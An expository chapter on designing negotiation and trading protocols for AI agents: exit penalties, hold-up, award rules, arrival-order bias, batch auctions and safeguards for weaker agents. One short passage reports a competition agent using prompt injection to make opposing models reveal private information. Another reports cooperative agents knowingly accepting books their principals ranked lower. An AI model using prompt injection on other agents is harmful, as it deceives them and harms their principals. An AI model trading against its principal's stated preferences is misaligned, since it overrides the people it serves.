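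Suppose a seller has agreed to a price of 70 with a buyer that values the good at 100, and a second buyer then offers more. If the penalty for leaving the deal is 30, the seller leaves only for a price above 100, because it needs more than 70 after paying the penalty. The first buyer loses a gain of 30 and receives 30, so it is no worse off. The second buyer would pay more than 100 only if it valued the good at more than 100, so the good goes to the buyer that values it more. The table shows the effects of other penalties when nobody has spent anything on the deal yet.

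| Penalty | Seller leaves for a price above | Second buyer offers 95 | Second buyer offers 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | Seller gains 25, first buyer loses 30 | Seller gains 40, first buyer loses 30 |
| 20 | 90 | Seller gains 5, first buyer loses 10 | Seller gains 20, first buyer loses 10 |
| 30 | 100 | Seller stays | Seller gains 10, first buyer loses nothing |
| 50 | 120 | Seller stays | Seller stays, and they miss a gain of 10 |

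A penalty of 20 is too low to prevent wasteful exits. If the second buyer values the good at 97 and offers 95, the seller leaves, even though the first buyer values the good more. A penalty of 50 keeps the seller in the agreement even when leaving would earn enough to compensate the first buyer in full.

The buyer's penalty should also be 30, the amount the seller would lose. The buyer then leaves only if it finds the good for less than 40, which means another seller can supply it more cheaply. But each agent gains by exaggerating its loss. If the buyer claims a value of 120, the seller's penalty rises to 50. Sandholm and Lesser advise letting the agents choose the penalties when they make the contract, rather than fixing them in the protocol.

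The right to leave can also make possible a deal that at least one side would refuse if it were fully binding. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, a customer and a provider negotiate over a job before either has seen its best alternative. The customer's alternative is equally likely to cost anywhere from 0 to 100, and the provider's is equally likely to pay anywhere from 0 to 110. The customer won't commit to more than 50 and the provider won't commit to less than 55, so no binding price works. If they instead agree on 52.5, with a penalty for leaving of 30 for the customer and 20 for the provider, the customer pays 45.8 on average and the provider earns 61.7. Both do better than they would by waiting, because each can still take an unusually good alternative.

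This result depends on how well the agents estimate each other's prospects. If they misjudge those prospects, they can sign a contract that looks profitable to both but makes one of them worse off.

### Waiting for the other side to leave first

An agent that wants to leave may stay, hoping the other side will leave and pay the penalty. Suppose the provider in this example has found another job that pays 80 and has to decide first.

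1. The customer leaves only if it has found a quote below 22.5, since 22.5 plus its penalty of 30 equals the agreed 52.5. The chance of this is 22.5%.
2. If the customer leaves, the provider takes the other job and collects 30, for a total of 110. If the customer stays, the provider earns 52.5.
3. By staying, the provider therefore earns 0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5 = 65.4 on average.
4. By leaving, it earns 80 − 20 = 60, so it stays.

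With this chance of collecting a penalty, the provider leaves only for a job that pays more than 87, instead of any that pays more than 72.5.

The waiting can trap both sides in a bad deal. If the customer has found a quote of 25, it stays too, because leaving would cost it 55 in total. The provider then works for 52.5 when it could have earned 80 elsewhere, and the customer pays 52.5 when it could have paid 25. Each is 27.5 worse off than if they had simply parted.

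Sandholm and Lesser recommend that agents announce in turn whether they are leaving. Theory then predicts a single outcome, and the agent that decides last doesn't have to guess what the other will do. But without a trusted platform, each agent will want to be last. They can remove the advantage of going last by exchanging encrypted decisions and releasing the keys only after both decisions have arrived.

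### Reopening a deal

The customer and the provider could escape their bad deal by agreeing to cancel it without penalties, if the protocol lets agents reopen a deal by mutual consent. The protocol must also specify whose consent counts. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) argues that this should depend on a person's standing in the commitment, not on rank. For example, if a supplier's agent has promised a customer delivery by Friday, the customer can release it from the promise, but a senior manager at the supplier can't.

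But an agent may consent only because it has no good alternative left. Suppose the seller spends its 40 on making the good to the buyer's specification, and nobody else would pay more than 10 for it. The buyer leaves the deal, pays the penalty of 30, and offers 11 for the same good. The seller accepts because 11 is more than 10. The buyer has paid 41 instead of 70, and the seller's gain has shrunk from 30 to 1. Economists call this *hold-up*. A seller that foresees a large enough loss will not make the good.

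The penalty of 30 was right when the agents signed, but once the seller has made the good, the seller loses 60 if the buyer leaves. If the penalty rises to 60 when production starts, leaving and buying again costs the buyer 71, so the buyer has no reason to do it. Sandholm and Lesser also recommend penalties that rise with time, mainly to stop agents from repeatedly leaving and rejoining the same deals.

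Language models exploit hold-up. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a seller's agent that could invest in adapting a product to one buyer. In some games, the buyer had an *option*, the right but not the duty to buy at a set price. Sellers invested only when the option ruled out renegotiation. In a related test, once a seller had invested, buyers would pay at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to them.

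If the agents can renegotiate, the buyer can let the option lapse after the seller has invested and then offer far less. If they can't, the buyer must either pay the set price or go without the good. The set price must be higher than both the seller's cost and the unadapted good's value to the buyer, but lower than the adapted good's value to the buyer. In the running example, 70 would work if the good were worth 60 to the buyer before the seller adapted it and 100 afterwards.

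Unlike in many of the earlier experiments, the models' investment and buying choices matched backward induction exactly, and the investment choices stayed the same without the instruction to maximise profit. These were single encounters with few possible moves, so the results may differ in longer relationships. A ban on renegotiation also has to be enforceable. A platform can refuse to record a second contract for the same good, but the agents may be able to sign one elsewhere.

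### Matching the rule to the deal

The right amount of flexibility depends mostly on how fast circumstances change and how much either side spends or gives up because it relies on the deal.

| | Little reliance on the deal | Heavy reliance on the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow change** | Office paper: a binding deal, with a few minutes to cancel after an error | A custom machine part: a binding deal, with the buyer's payment on deposit and no reopening after production starts |
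| **Fast change** | Spare computing time: offers that expire within seconds, and an exit penalty equal to the other side's lost gain | Catering for a large event: an exit penalty that rises as the caterer spends, and reopening by mutual consent while the old deal stays in force |

When circumstances change slowly, agents seldom need to leave a deal, so making it binding does them little harm. With a short cancellation period, they can catch most mistakes, such as a unit price entered in the wrong field. The period should end before either side has spent anything on the deal.

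Catering is the hardest of these cases because both sides need flexibility and both can exploit it. If the number of guests falls from 200 to 120, a smaller order may suit everyone. But a customer could also demand a discount on the morning of the event, when the caterer has already bought the food. Keeping the original deal in force lets the caterer refuse, provided the customer's penalty for cancelling covers both the caterer's spending so far and its lost profit.

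Reliance can also grow during a deal. A factory that has ordered a machine part relies on it much more after stopping a production line to install it. The seller could then demand more money to deliver the part. The seller's penalty should therefore rise as the buyer's reliance grows, and the contract can tie each increase to an event that the platform can record, such as the start of production or the date of the planned shutdown.

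## Running negotiations with many agents at once

When a buyer's agent asks ten sellers for a price, nobody assigns the order of moves. The seller with the fastest software makes the first offer, and whether that helps the seller depends on how long the buyer waits before choosing. A protocol for many agents therefore needs a rule about when offers arrive as well as rules about turns.

### Calls, proposals and awards

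Smith's Contract Net remains a common starting point. An agent with a task, the *manager*, sends a call for proposals with a deadline. Possible contractors send proposals or decline, and the manager awards the task to one of them. The manager also needs a rule for when to stop waiting. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes a message exchange for personal agents with three such rules. The manager can take the first valid proposal, wait for a limited time, or wait until everyone has replied.

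Suppose three proposals, worth 20, 35 and 50 to the manager, arrive after 1, 4 and 9 seconds. The table shows the manager's gain after subtracting the penalty for waiting.

| Award rule | Proposal chosen | Seconds waited | Gain if a second costs 1 | Gain if a second costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valid proposal | 20 | 1 | 19 | 15 |
| Five-second window | 35 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| Wait for all | 50 | 9 | 41 | 5 |

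The most patient rule is best when waiting costs less than 3.75 per second. At 3.75, all three rules yield 16.25, and above that the ranking reverses. At a cost of 5 per second, shortening the window from five seconds to four would have raised the yield from 10 to 15, because nothing arrives in the fifth second.

A manager that knows roughly how prices vary can do better by setting a price limit. Suppose a new price arrives every second and is equally likely to fall anywhere from 20 to 100. If the lowest price so far is p, waiting for one more lowers it by (p − 20)²/160 on average. The manager should stop when this expected saving is less than the cost of waiting another second. It should therefore accept any price below about 33 if a second costs 1, or below about 48 if a second costs 5. Taking the first valid proposal is a good rule if "valid" includes a sensible price limit.

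Waiting for everyone also requires a time limit, or a single silent contractor can block the award. Lorenzoni and colleagues tested their exchange with up to 12 contractors, but these were simple scripts that replied within milliseconds, so waiting for all of them added almost no delay, whereas language models take seconds to reply. The tests also measured only speed and message volume, so they can't show which rule leads to the best proposals.

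The award rule also changes the prices sellers ask. Suppose three sellers with costs of 40, 50 and 60 know each other's costs and compete for a buyer that values the good at 100. If the buyer takes the first price below 100, the fastest seller can ask 99, even if its cost is 60. If the buyer waits for all three prices and takes the lowest, the seller with a cost of 40 has to ask less than 50. At a price of 49, the buyer gains 51 instead of 1, and the good comes from the lowest-cost seller.

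The manager should keep proposals secret until the window closes. Otherwise, each seller has reason to wait and then barely undercut the best price so far. In the simulated market of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents could see the best current offer and improved on it by the smallest amount allowed.

### How arrival order affected sales in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models do when proposals arrive one after another. In this simulated market from Microsoft, a customer's agent searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with businesses, receives order proposals and pays for the one it chooses. Businesses can only respond, so the order of their proposals depends on which businesses the agent contacts and how fast each one answers.

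Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The researchers valued an order that met all these needs at twice the average price of its items, and any other order at nothing. If the items usually cost 20 in total, a customer gains 22 from a suitable restaurant that charges 18. The same customer loses 15 if it pays 15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating it wanted. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 and 300. Separate versions covered Mexican restaurants and contractors.

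The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several small open models. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and tested order in two ways.

In the first test, three identical businesses appeared in different positions in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the last of the three in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

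Every model tested favoured the business whose proposal arrived first, which won between 60% and 100% of sales. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time under some conditions. The second and third proposals often won between 0% and 7%.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The figure compares the sales of early and late proposals, and at least one case fell below that range. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage. The researchers also didn't measure how much better a late proposal would have to be to win, so the figure doesn't show how much quality agents would sacrifice for speed.

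Another of their experiments suggests that this habit hurts customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply first and win the order. But most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, so this can't be the whole explanation.

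All of these models are more than a year old and have successors. In the experiment with longer search results, GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. No one seems to have repeated the proposal test with the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up is *PriceBench* (2026), which tests booking agents. It tries to measure a model's preferences over price, quality and brand only after the model has shown that the order of the options doesn't drive its choices.

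*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* found that the first offer in a market pulled later offers strongly towards it, even those from agents on the opposite side that were free to ignore it. An operator should therefore assume that its agents favour early proposals until it has tested them.

### Why waiting is not enough

A waiting period ensures that the agent has several proposals to compare, but the agent may still favour whichever is listed first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an experiment on how sellers' marketing sways AI shoppers, found a strong bias of this kind. The better models in Magentic Marketplace's search test chose evenly, but other models may not.

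Suppose the manager in the earlier example waits nine seconds for all three proposals and lists them in order of arrival. Each second of waiting reduces its payoff by 1. Its agent then picks the first proposal 60% of the time, the second 27% and the third 13%, whatever they are worth. These are roughly GPT-4.1's rates when it hired contractors.

| How the agent chooses | Average value | Gain after waiting |
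|---|---|---|
| Takes the first proposal at once | 20 | 19 |
| Waits, then favours the top of a list in order of arrival | 28 | 19 |
| Waits, then favours the top of a shuffled list | 35 | 26 |
| Waits, then takes the proposal with the highest score | 50 | 41 |

Waiting by itself brings no net benefit here, because the better choices only just make up for the delay. Shuffling gives each seller an equal chance of being listed first, so a seller no longer gains by answering in one second instead of four. But the agent still picks without regard to quality, so the buyer gets only an average proposal.

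Shuffling is also a useful test. If an agent keeps changing its choice when it sees the same three proposals in different orders, it isn't choosing on merit. The platform can then take the agent's most frequent choice or send the decision to a person.

Side-by-side scoring applies the same criteria to every proposal. For a restaurant order, software can check that each proposal includes all the items and features, subtract its price from the value of the order, and pick the highest result. The buyer needs the language model only for what software can't check, such as whether a menu suits a business lunch. The model can score each proposal in a separate request, so that no proposal comes first. The formula may leave out something the buyer cares about, and sellers that know the formula will neglect whatever it omits.

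### Frequent batch auctions

Stock exchanges had a similar problem with speed long before AI agents did. On most exchanges, trading is continuous, and a computer handles orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a seller has a standing offer at 70 when news raises the market price to 90. The seller rushes to cancel while several buyers rush to accept. A fraction of a millisecond can decide whether a buyer gains 20 at the seller's expense.

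*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains that more competition only raises the speed a trading firm needs to win the race, and firms keep spending on technology with little value to society.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions* as a remedy in 2015. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, collects the orders that arrive in each, and carries them out together at a single price. In the example, the seller has until the end of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, buyers that want the good have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards 90.

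Suppose three buyers bid 95, 80 and 60 in one interval, and three sellers ask 45, 55 and 75. At any price between 60 and 75, two buyers and two sellers want to trade. If the exchange chooses the midpoint of that range, both sales take place at 67.5, regardless of which orders came first. In Erdogan and colleagues' double auction, by contrast, each pair traded at its own midpoint. If a buyer bid too low and the paired seller asked too much, their sale could fail even when others would have traded with them.

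One objection is that speed still helps near the end of an interval, because a slow trader may miss it. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for two traders that react to the same event, which is equally likely to occur at any moment in the interval. If the interval lasts L and the slower trader lags by g, its chance of winning is

½ × (L − g)/L

This assumes that each trader is equally likely to win if their orders land in the same batch. With a lag of one millisecond, the slower trader wins 25% of the time when intervals last two milliseconds and 33% when they last three.

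Making the intervals much longer than the lag reduces the slower agent's disadvantage. If two language models answered three seconds apart, the slower one would win 20% of the time with five-second intervals and 47.5% with one-minute intervals. The problem is smaller still in a Contract Net because the window opens when the manager sends its call, so a contractor that reliably answers in four seconds never misses a five-second window.

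Batching also makes everyone wait, including traders whom delay harms. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) emphasises both this harm and traders' uncertainty about whether their orders will go through. For example, if three buyers offer exactly the clearing price and only one unit is left, the exchange picks one of them at random. A few seconds' delay is trivial for an agent buying office chairs, but even a minute may matter to one replacing a server during an outage, so a platform could run a separate fixed-price market for urgent orders.

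*From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) raises a different objection, based on a model in which short batches do little to stabilise prices and batches would have to last about an hour to make a real difference. This is a good reason not to expect batching to prevent crashes, but it doesn't weaken the case for using batching to end speed races, since that needs only much shorter intervals.

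Agents may also learn to submit their orders at the last moment, when others have no time to react. Keeping orders secret until the batch closes removes most of the benefit of waiting. In its review of earlier work, *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) mentions another proposal, to vary the length of each auction at random.

*Minimalist Market Design* reports that major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions. But in European share trading, batch auctions are a growing category of trading venue, according to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*. In April 2026, the European Union's markets regulator noted that continuous trading on public exchanges declined between 2022 and 2025, and that more trading in these auctions partly offset the decline.

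Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, argues that current standards for commerce between agents lack a layer for deciding who gets what, a gap that batching could help to fill. Batching suits standard goods best, because a single price can't settle a market in which every proposal has a different delivery date and warranty. In such a market, a platform can still collect proposals in batches, but it has to score them.

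Batching replies might also affect which models firms use. If the fastest reply wins, a seller has reason to choose a small, quick model over one that takes ten seconds to work out a better proposal. If replies are collected in one-minute batches, the slower model is at little disadvantage.

### Two real markets with Claude agents

Anthropic has run two markets in which its employees' agents traded real goods. In the first, *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a budget of 100 dollars. Their agents then traded in a Slack channel without consulting them. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars.

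The agents had no preset negotiation protocol, but they had a turn rule. The software activated them at random, and an active agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Anthropic compared two models in parallel runs. Sellers with Claude Opus 4.5 earned 2.68 dollars more for the same item than sellers with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid 2.45 dollars less. Neither model could get extra turns by answering faster, so the differences probably come from how well each one bargained.

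The experiment provides little evidence about whether random activation is a good rule, because Anthropic used it in all four runs. The experiment may also have succeeded partly because the participants were colleagues with little reason to exploit each other. Anthropic calls it a pilot with a self-selected group.

The form of random activation can matter. If the software goes through all 69 agents in a new random order each time, every agent gets one turn per pass. If it draws an agent at random for each turn, an agent has more than a one-in-three chance of getting no turn in 69 draws. The shuffled pass is fairer for time-sensitive goods, because with separate draws a buyer could lose an item to a rival simply for not being drawn.

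Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. The participants also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its principal. The agents ordered 61% of book pairs the same way as their principals, compared with 50% for random guessing.

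Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, and less because they traded badly. Better turn rules can't fix that, because an agent that wrongly believes its principal likes crime novels will trade for the wrong book under any protocol.

Anthropic also ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* story. Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. These comparisons don't show how turn rules affect a trading floor, but repeating the same swaps with random turns, fixed turns and batches would be an easy way to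 find out.

### Bargaining in parallel without committing twice

An agent with several possible partners gains by talking to all of them before it chooses. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller with a list price of $34.99 and three buyers. All three opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50, which revealed almost nothing about their budgets. The seller, an untrained agent, immediately pursued the buyer that had bid $10.50, whose budget was only $25.40, and ignored the others, one of which had a budget of $40.11. It captured 1.5% of the available surplus.

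After training, the agent spent its first three turns quoting the list price to each buyer. Two buyers barely changed their bids, while the richest raised its bid from 10.45 to 18.00. The agent then concentrated on that buyer, sold at 32.50 and captured 84.7%. These two transcripts are selected examples, but they illustrate what an agent loses by choosing a partner based on its opening bid.

Parallel negotiations are risky when offers are binding. Suppose a buyer needs one unit, which it values at 100, and each of two sellers has a 60% chance of accepting an offer of 70. The table shows the buyer's average gain, ignoring the cost of delay.

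| How the buyer makes its offers | Average gain |
|---|---|
| To one seller only | 18 |
| To both at once, both binding | 0 |
| To both at once, with a penalty of 30 for leaving a deal | 14.4 |
| To the second seller only if the first refuses | 25.2 |
| To both at once, with the first acceptance cancelling the other offer | 25.2 |

If the buyer makes two binding offers, there is a 36% chance that both sellers accept. The buyer then pays 140 for two units and has no use for one of them. On average, that loss of 40 cancels everything the buyer gains when only one seller accepts. An exit penalty limits this loss, but the buyer would still do better by approaching a single seller.

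The last two methods are equally profitable here, but the last is faster. It requires a platform that records acceptances one at a time and immediately cancels the remaining offer. The sellers also need to know that the offer may be cancelled. Otherwise, a seller might turn away another customer for a deal that no longer exists.

*Learning to Sell* (2026) uses a simple version of this protection in a simulated market with several products. A shared board shows which items are available and which have been sold. Buyers can't make offers for sold items, and each buyer can complete only one purchase. A platform that uses such a board also has to check an item's status again when it records each deal, because two buyers can see the same item listed as available and accept it at almost the same moment.

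Contractors run the same risk in a Contract Net. A repair firm with one free technician may answer two calls and win both jobs. If its proposals are binding, it will probably bid for one job at a time, and the other manager will have fewer proposals to choose from. A long award window makes this worse, because it ties up the technician while the manager waits. The protocol can instead let the contractor confirm the award before it becomes final, while the manager keeps its second choice open. The confirmation period should be short, because a contractor could use a long one to look for better work.

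An agent buying several things that are useful only together needs another safeguard. If a traveller's agent books a flight and then finds no hotel, it has wasted the fare. The platform can let the agent hold a flight and a hotel room for 30 seconds, then confirm or release both. Like an irrevocable offer, each hold gives the buyer a free option at the seller's expense, so it should last no longer than the agent needs to check the other booking.

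Agents can also commit twice because they act before reading their messages. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. For group food orders, blocking agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than simply rerunning them.

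A trading platform could apply the same rule by refusing to record an agent's acceptance while that agent has an unread platform notice about the deal, such as "sold" or "accepted". The rule should not cover messages from other agents, because a rival could then keep an agent from buying by flooding its inbox.

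## Protecting weaker agents from exploitation

Random turns, batches and shuffled lists give every agent the same chance to make a deal, but they don't make the agents equally good at bargaining. A buyer with a weak agent can lose most of the surplus under rules that favour neither side. Before changing a rule to protect that buyer, a designer needs to know how much of the uneven result comes from the rule.

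### Separating the rules from the agents

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* kept the rules fixed and tested five models from 2025 in all 25 combinations of buyer and seller. Each pair negotiated over the same 600 goods, making 15,000 negotiations in total. The seller posted a price, the buyer answered, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. The table shows four of the pairings, with each split applied to the sale used as a running example.

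| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share | Price in the running sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 38.2% | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 51.5% | 70.9 |
| o3 | o3 | 67.7% | 80.6 |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% | 93.0 |

The rules were the same in every row, so the models account for the price difference of 30. The set-up may still have favoured sellers, who took 63% of the surplus on average even though every model bought and sold equally often. The researchers attributed this to the seller's right to name the first price. But agents could also look up past prices, and even the lowest of these was always above the seller's cost, so an agent that treated them as fair would also have favoured the seller. The researchers never varied the protocol, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

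The second and third rows suggest that a position in the protocol helps an agent more if the agent can use it well. Two DeepSeek agents split the surplus almost evenly, but when two o3 agents negotiated, the seller took two thirds of it. Giving both sides the same model therefore doesn't guarantee an even split.

Liang and Xu paired the top models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal. Each pair negotiated 480 times, with each model buying in half and selling in the other half.

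| Pair | First model's share as buyer | First model's share as seller | First model's average | Buyers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 57.0% | 55.7% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 38.8% | 58.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 40.9% | 53.7% | 62.8% |

Gemini did about equally well as a buyer and as a seller against GPT-5.2, but against Qwen3-Max its share was 40 points lower when it sold than when it bought. The rules alone can't explain this gap, because buyers had no advantage under the same rules when Gemini faced GPT-5.2. Qwen3-Max bargained far better as a buyer than as a seller.

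Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider and role can outweigh its capability. Changing which company's model acted as the seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 points, while swapping GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini changed it by 17. They rank capability by each company's own product range, so Qwen3-Max could be weaker than the other two top models. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the pair realised 98.7% of the surplus before the cost of delay, compared with 98.2% for GPT-5.2 and 99.8% for Gemini. The figure fell to 91.9% when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% when it sold to Gemini, but stayed above 98% when it bought from either, so its weakness seems to be mainly in selling.

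A firm can't predict these results by testing a model only against itself. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91% of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers, but 61% from Gemini sellers. *SidConArena* (2026), a bargaining game for several players, also found that how much a model earns when playing with copies of itself is related to, but not the same as, how well it competes against other models.

### Stronger agents create more and take more

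A capable agent can enlarge the surplus and still leave its opponent worse off than a weaker agent would. Suppose a good with late delivery costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. If the seller has a weak agent, it sells the good at 70 and the buyer gains 30. A stronger agent notices that early delivery costs the seller only 5 more and is worth 20 more to the buyer, and sells that version at 95. The surplus rises from 60 to 75, but the buyer's gain falls to 25.

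*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), reports that more capable agents raised the joint gains and also took more from weaker ones, across more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models. The researchers measured capability by LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes between chatbot answers, and also varied how much each model could reason before acting.

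*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* uses three games. In item allocation, agents divide things they value differently. In treaty bargaining, they settle the terms of a diplomatic accord. In participatory budgeting, they decide how to fund shared projects. A 2026 Princeton thesis of the same name compares each agent's result with a fair share. In the first two games, the fair share comes from the division that maximises the product of the agents' gains. In budgeting, it comes from *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which agents pay in proportion to how much a project is worth to them. If a project costs 60 and is worth 80 to one agent and 40 to the other, they should pay 40 and 20. If the first agent persuades the second to pay half, the second gains 10 instead of 20.

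Treaty bargaining absorbed differences in capability more stably than the other two games. The nature of the games suggests some possible reasons, though they are only conjecture:

- If an item can't be divided, an agent that gives up one worth 30 loses all 30. Negotiators can often set a treaty's terms somewhere between two positions. If the weaker side wants emissions cut by 40% and the stronger wants 20%, a poor negotiator may settle for 25% instead of 30%.
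- A treaty binds both parties. Where they want the same term, the stronger agent can't keep the benefit for itself.
- In budgeting, a clever agent can hold back its money and wait for others to fund a project it will also use.

If the first reason is right, a designer could protect weaker agents by letting them divide quantities instead of awarding whole lots. But the evidence that treaties are safer is mixed. In the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and treaties. Scarce money in the budgeting game mostly caused failures to coordinate.

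According to *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, more capable models did not always get better results when the agents' interests were sharply opposed. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably help them bargain either.

Agents can also differ because of their instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes a 2025 MIT competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents bargained 180,098 times over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job contract. The researchers compared prompts and scenarios, not protocols, so the competition can't show which turn rules protect weaker agents.

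Warm agents, whose prompts stressed friendliness and empathy, won more for themselves on average, mainly because they closed more deals. Assertive agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. A harsh opponent therefore has some reason to hold back when a weak agent can walk away. That protection disappears if the weaker side has no alternative. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may stay even when the other treats it coldly.

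One of the agents that claimed the most value tried to get its opponents to reveal private information by using *prompt injection*, which is text written to make another model follow the writer's instructions. A person would probably have found the request odd and ignored it.

### Deals that lose money

Liang and Xu instructed every agent in their main experiment to reject loss-making contracts. At least one side still accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range ones and none between the strongest. Two old models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for nearly all of these acceptances, with rates of 36.2% and 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the weakest group but can reason, had a rate of 2.9%.

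Buyers made most of these mistakes, even though they knew more than the sellers. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, but a buyer has to estimate how many units it will resell. Suppose a buyer with an average demand of 40 units orders 60 units for 2,500 and can resell them at 60 each. It will sell only about 40, for 2,400, so it loses about 100, while the seller, whose costs are 1,800, gains 700. The buyer can miss this loss if it assumes it will resell all 60 units, which would bring in 3,600 and leave a profit of 1,100.

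A strong opponent can also push an agent into a loss. In the Yale team's experiment, 200 of the 600 goods should not have sold because the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's value. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. An o3 seller never did so against an o3 buyer. With any other model as the buyer, the average rate was 0.4% or less.

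These models are all old now. Newer models almost never accepted such deals in TERMS-Bench, but they faced only a simulated opponent. A model that is safe against a simple script might still give in to a skilled agent, so these tests should include the strongest opponent available.

### What each protection stops

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A check against the reservation price | The buyer paying 105 | The buyer paying 99 |
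| Role rotation | One side making the last offer in every deal | The better agent gaining more in either role |
| A minimum time to respond | A demand for 99 with one second left | The buyer accepting 99 after a minute's thought |
| A mediator that splits the surplus | The seller talking the buyer up to 99 | The seller reporting a cost of 80 and getting 90 |
| Human approval above a threshold | One large order at a terrible price | A hundred small orders at a poor price |

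The check against the reservation price is the best supported. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check on both sides for weak models, and a simple price limit is easy to program. A deal with uncertain demand needs a more careful check. In the example with 60 units, the buyer pays about 41.7 per unit and can resell at 60, so a check that only compares those two prices would approve the deal despite the loss.

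The check should run on the principal's own side, and a blocked acceptance should look like an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, a seller could learn the buyer's limit by asking for 110, then 105, then 100, until the software stops blocking the deal.

A buyer can block a price of 99 by setting the check at 80, but it then loses every deal where the seller's cost is above 80. If the seller in the running example sets its own minimum at 85, they make no deal and lose a surplus of 60. It may be better to keep the true limit out of the agent's instructions. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard, and that the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. Some older models told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. A principal could tell its agent that the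 limit is 80, keep the true limit of 100 in the software, and decide for itself whether to accept when the best offer falls between the two.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether rotation, minimum response times or human approval protect weaker language-model agents. Liang and Xu deliberately left approval steps out of their design. Predictions about what these rules would achieve therefore have to rest on reasoning and related results.

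*Rotation* helps most when an agent is weak in only one role. Judging by Liang and Xu's pairings, a firm using Qwen3-Max against Gemini 3 Pro would keep 21% of the surplus if it always sold, but 41% if it sold half the time. A firm using GPT-5.2 against Gemini would keep about 44% in both cases. Consumers can't take turns as sellers, but a platform can still rotate who makes the first and last offers. In the two-offer version of the running sale, the predicted price is 46 when the seller opens and 94 when the buyer does, so equal turns give an average of 70. This assumes both agents use the last offer equally well. If a weak buyer offers 60 when it could have offered 41, the average price rises and the seller keeps an advantage despite the rotation.

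*A minimum time to respond* protects a slow model from losing its turn. It probably won't make the model a better bargainer, since longer reasoning didn't reliably help in the scaling experiments. Agents should be allowed to reply sooner. If every reply had to take 30 seconds, ten replies would take five minutes even when both agents were ready immediately.

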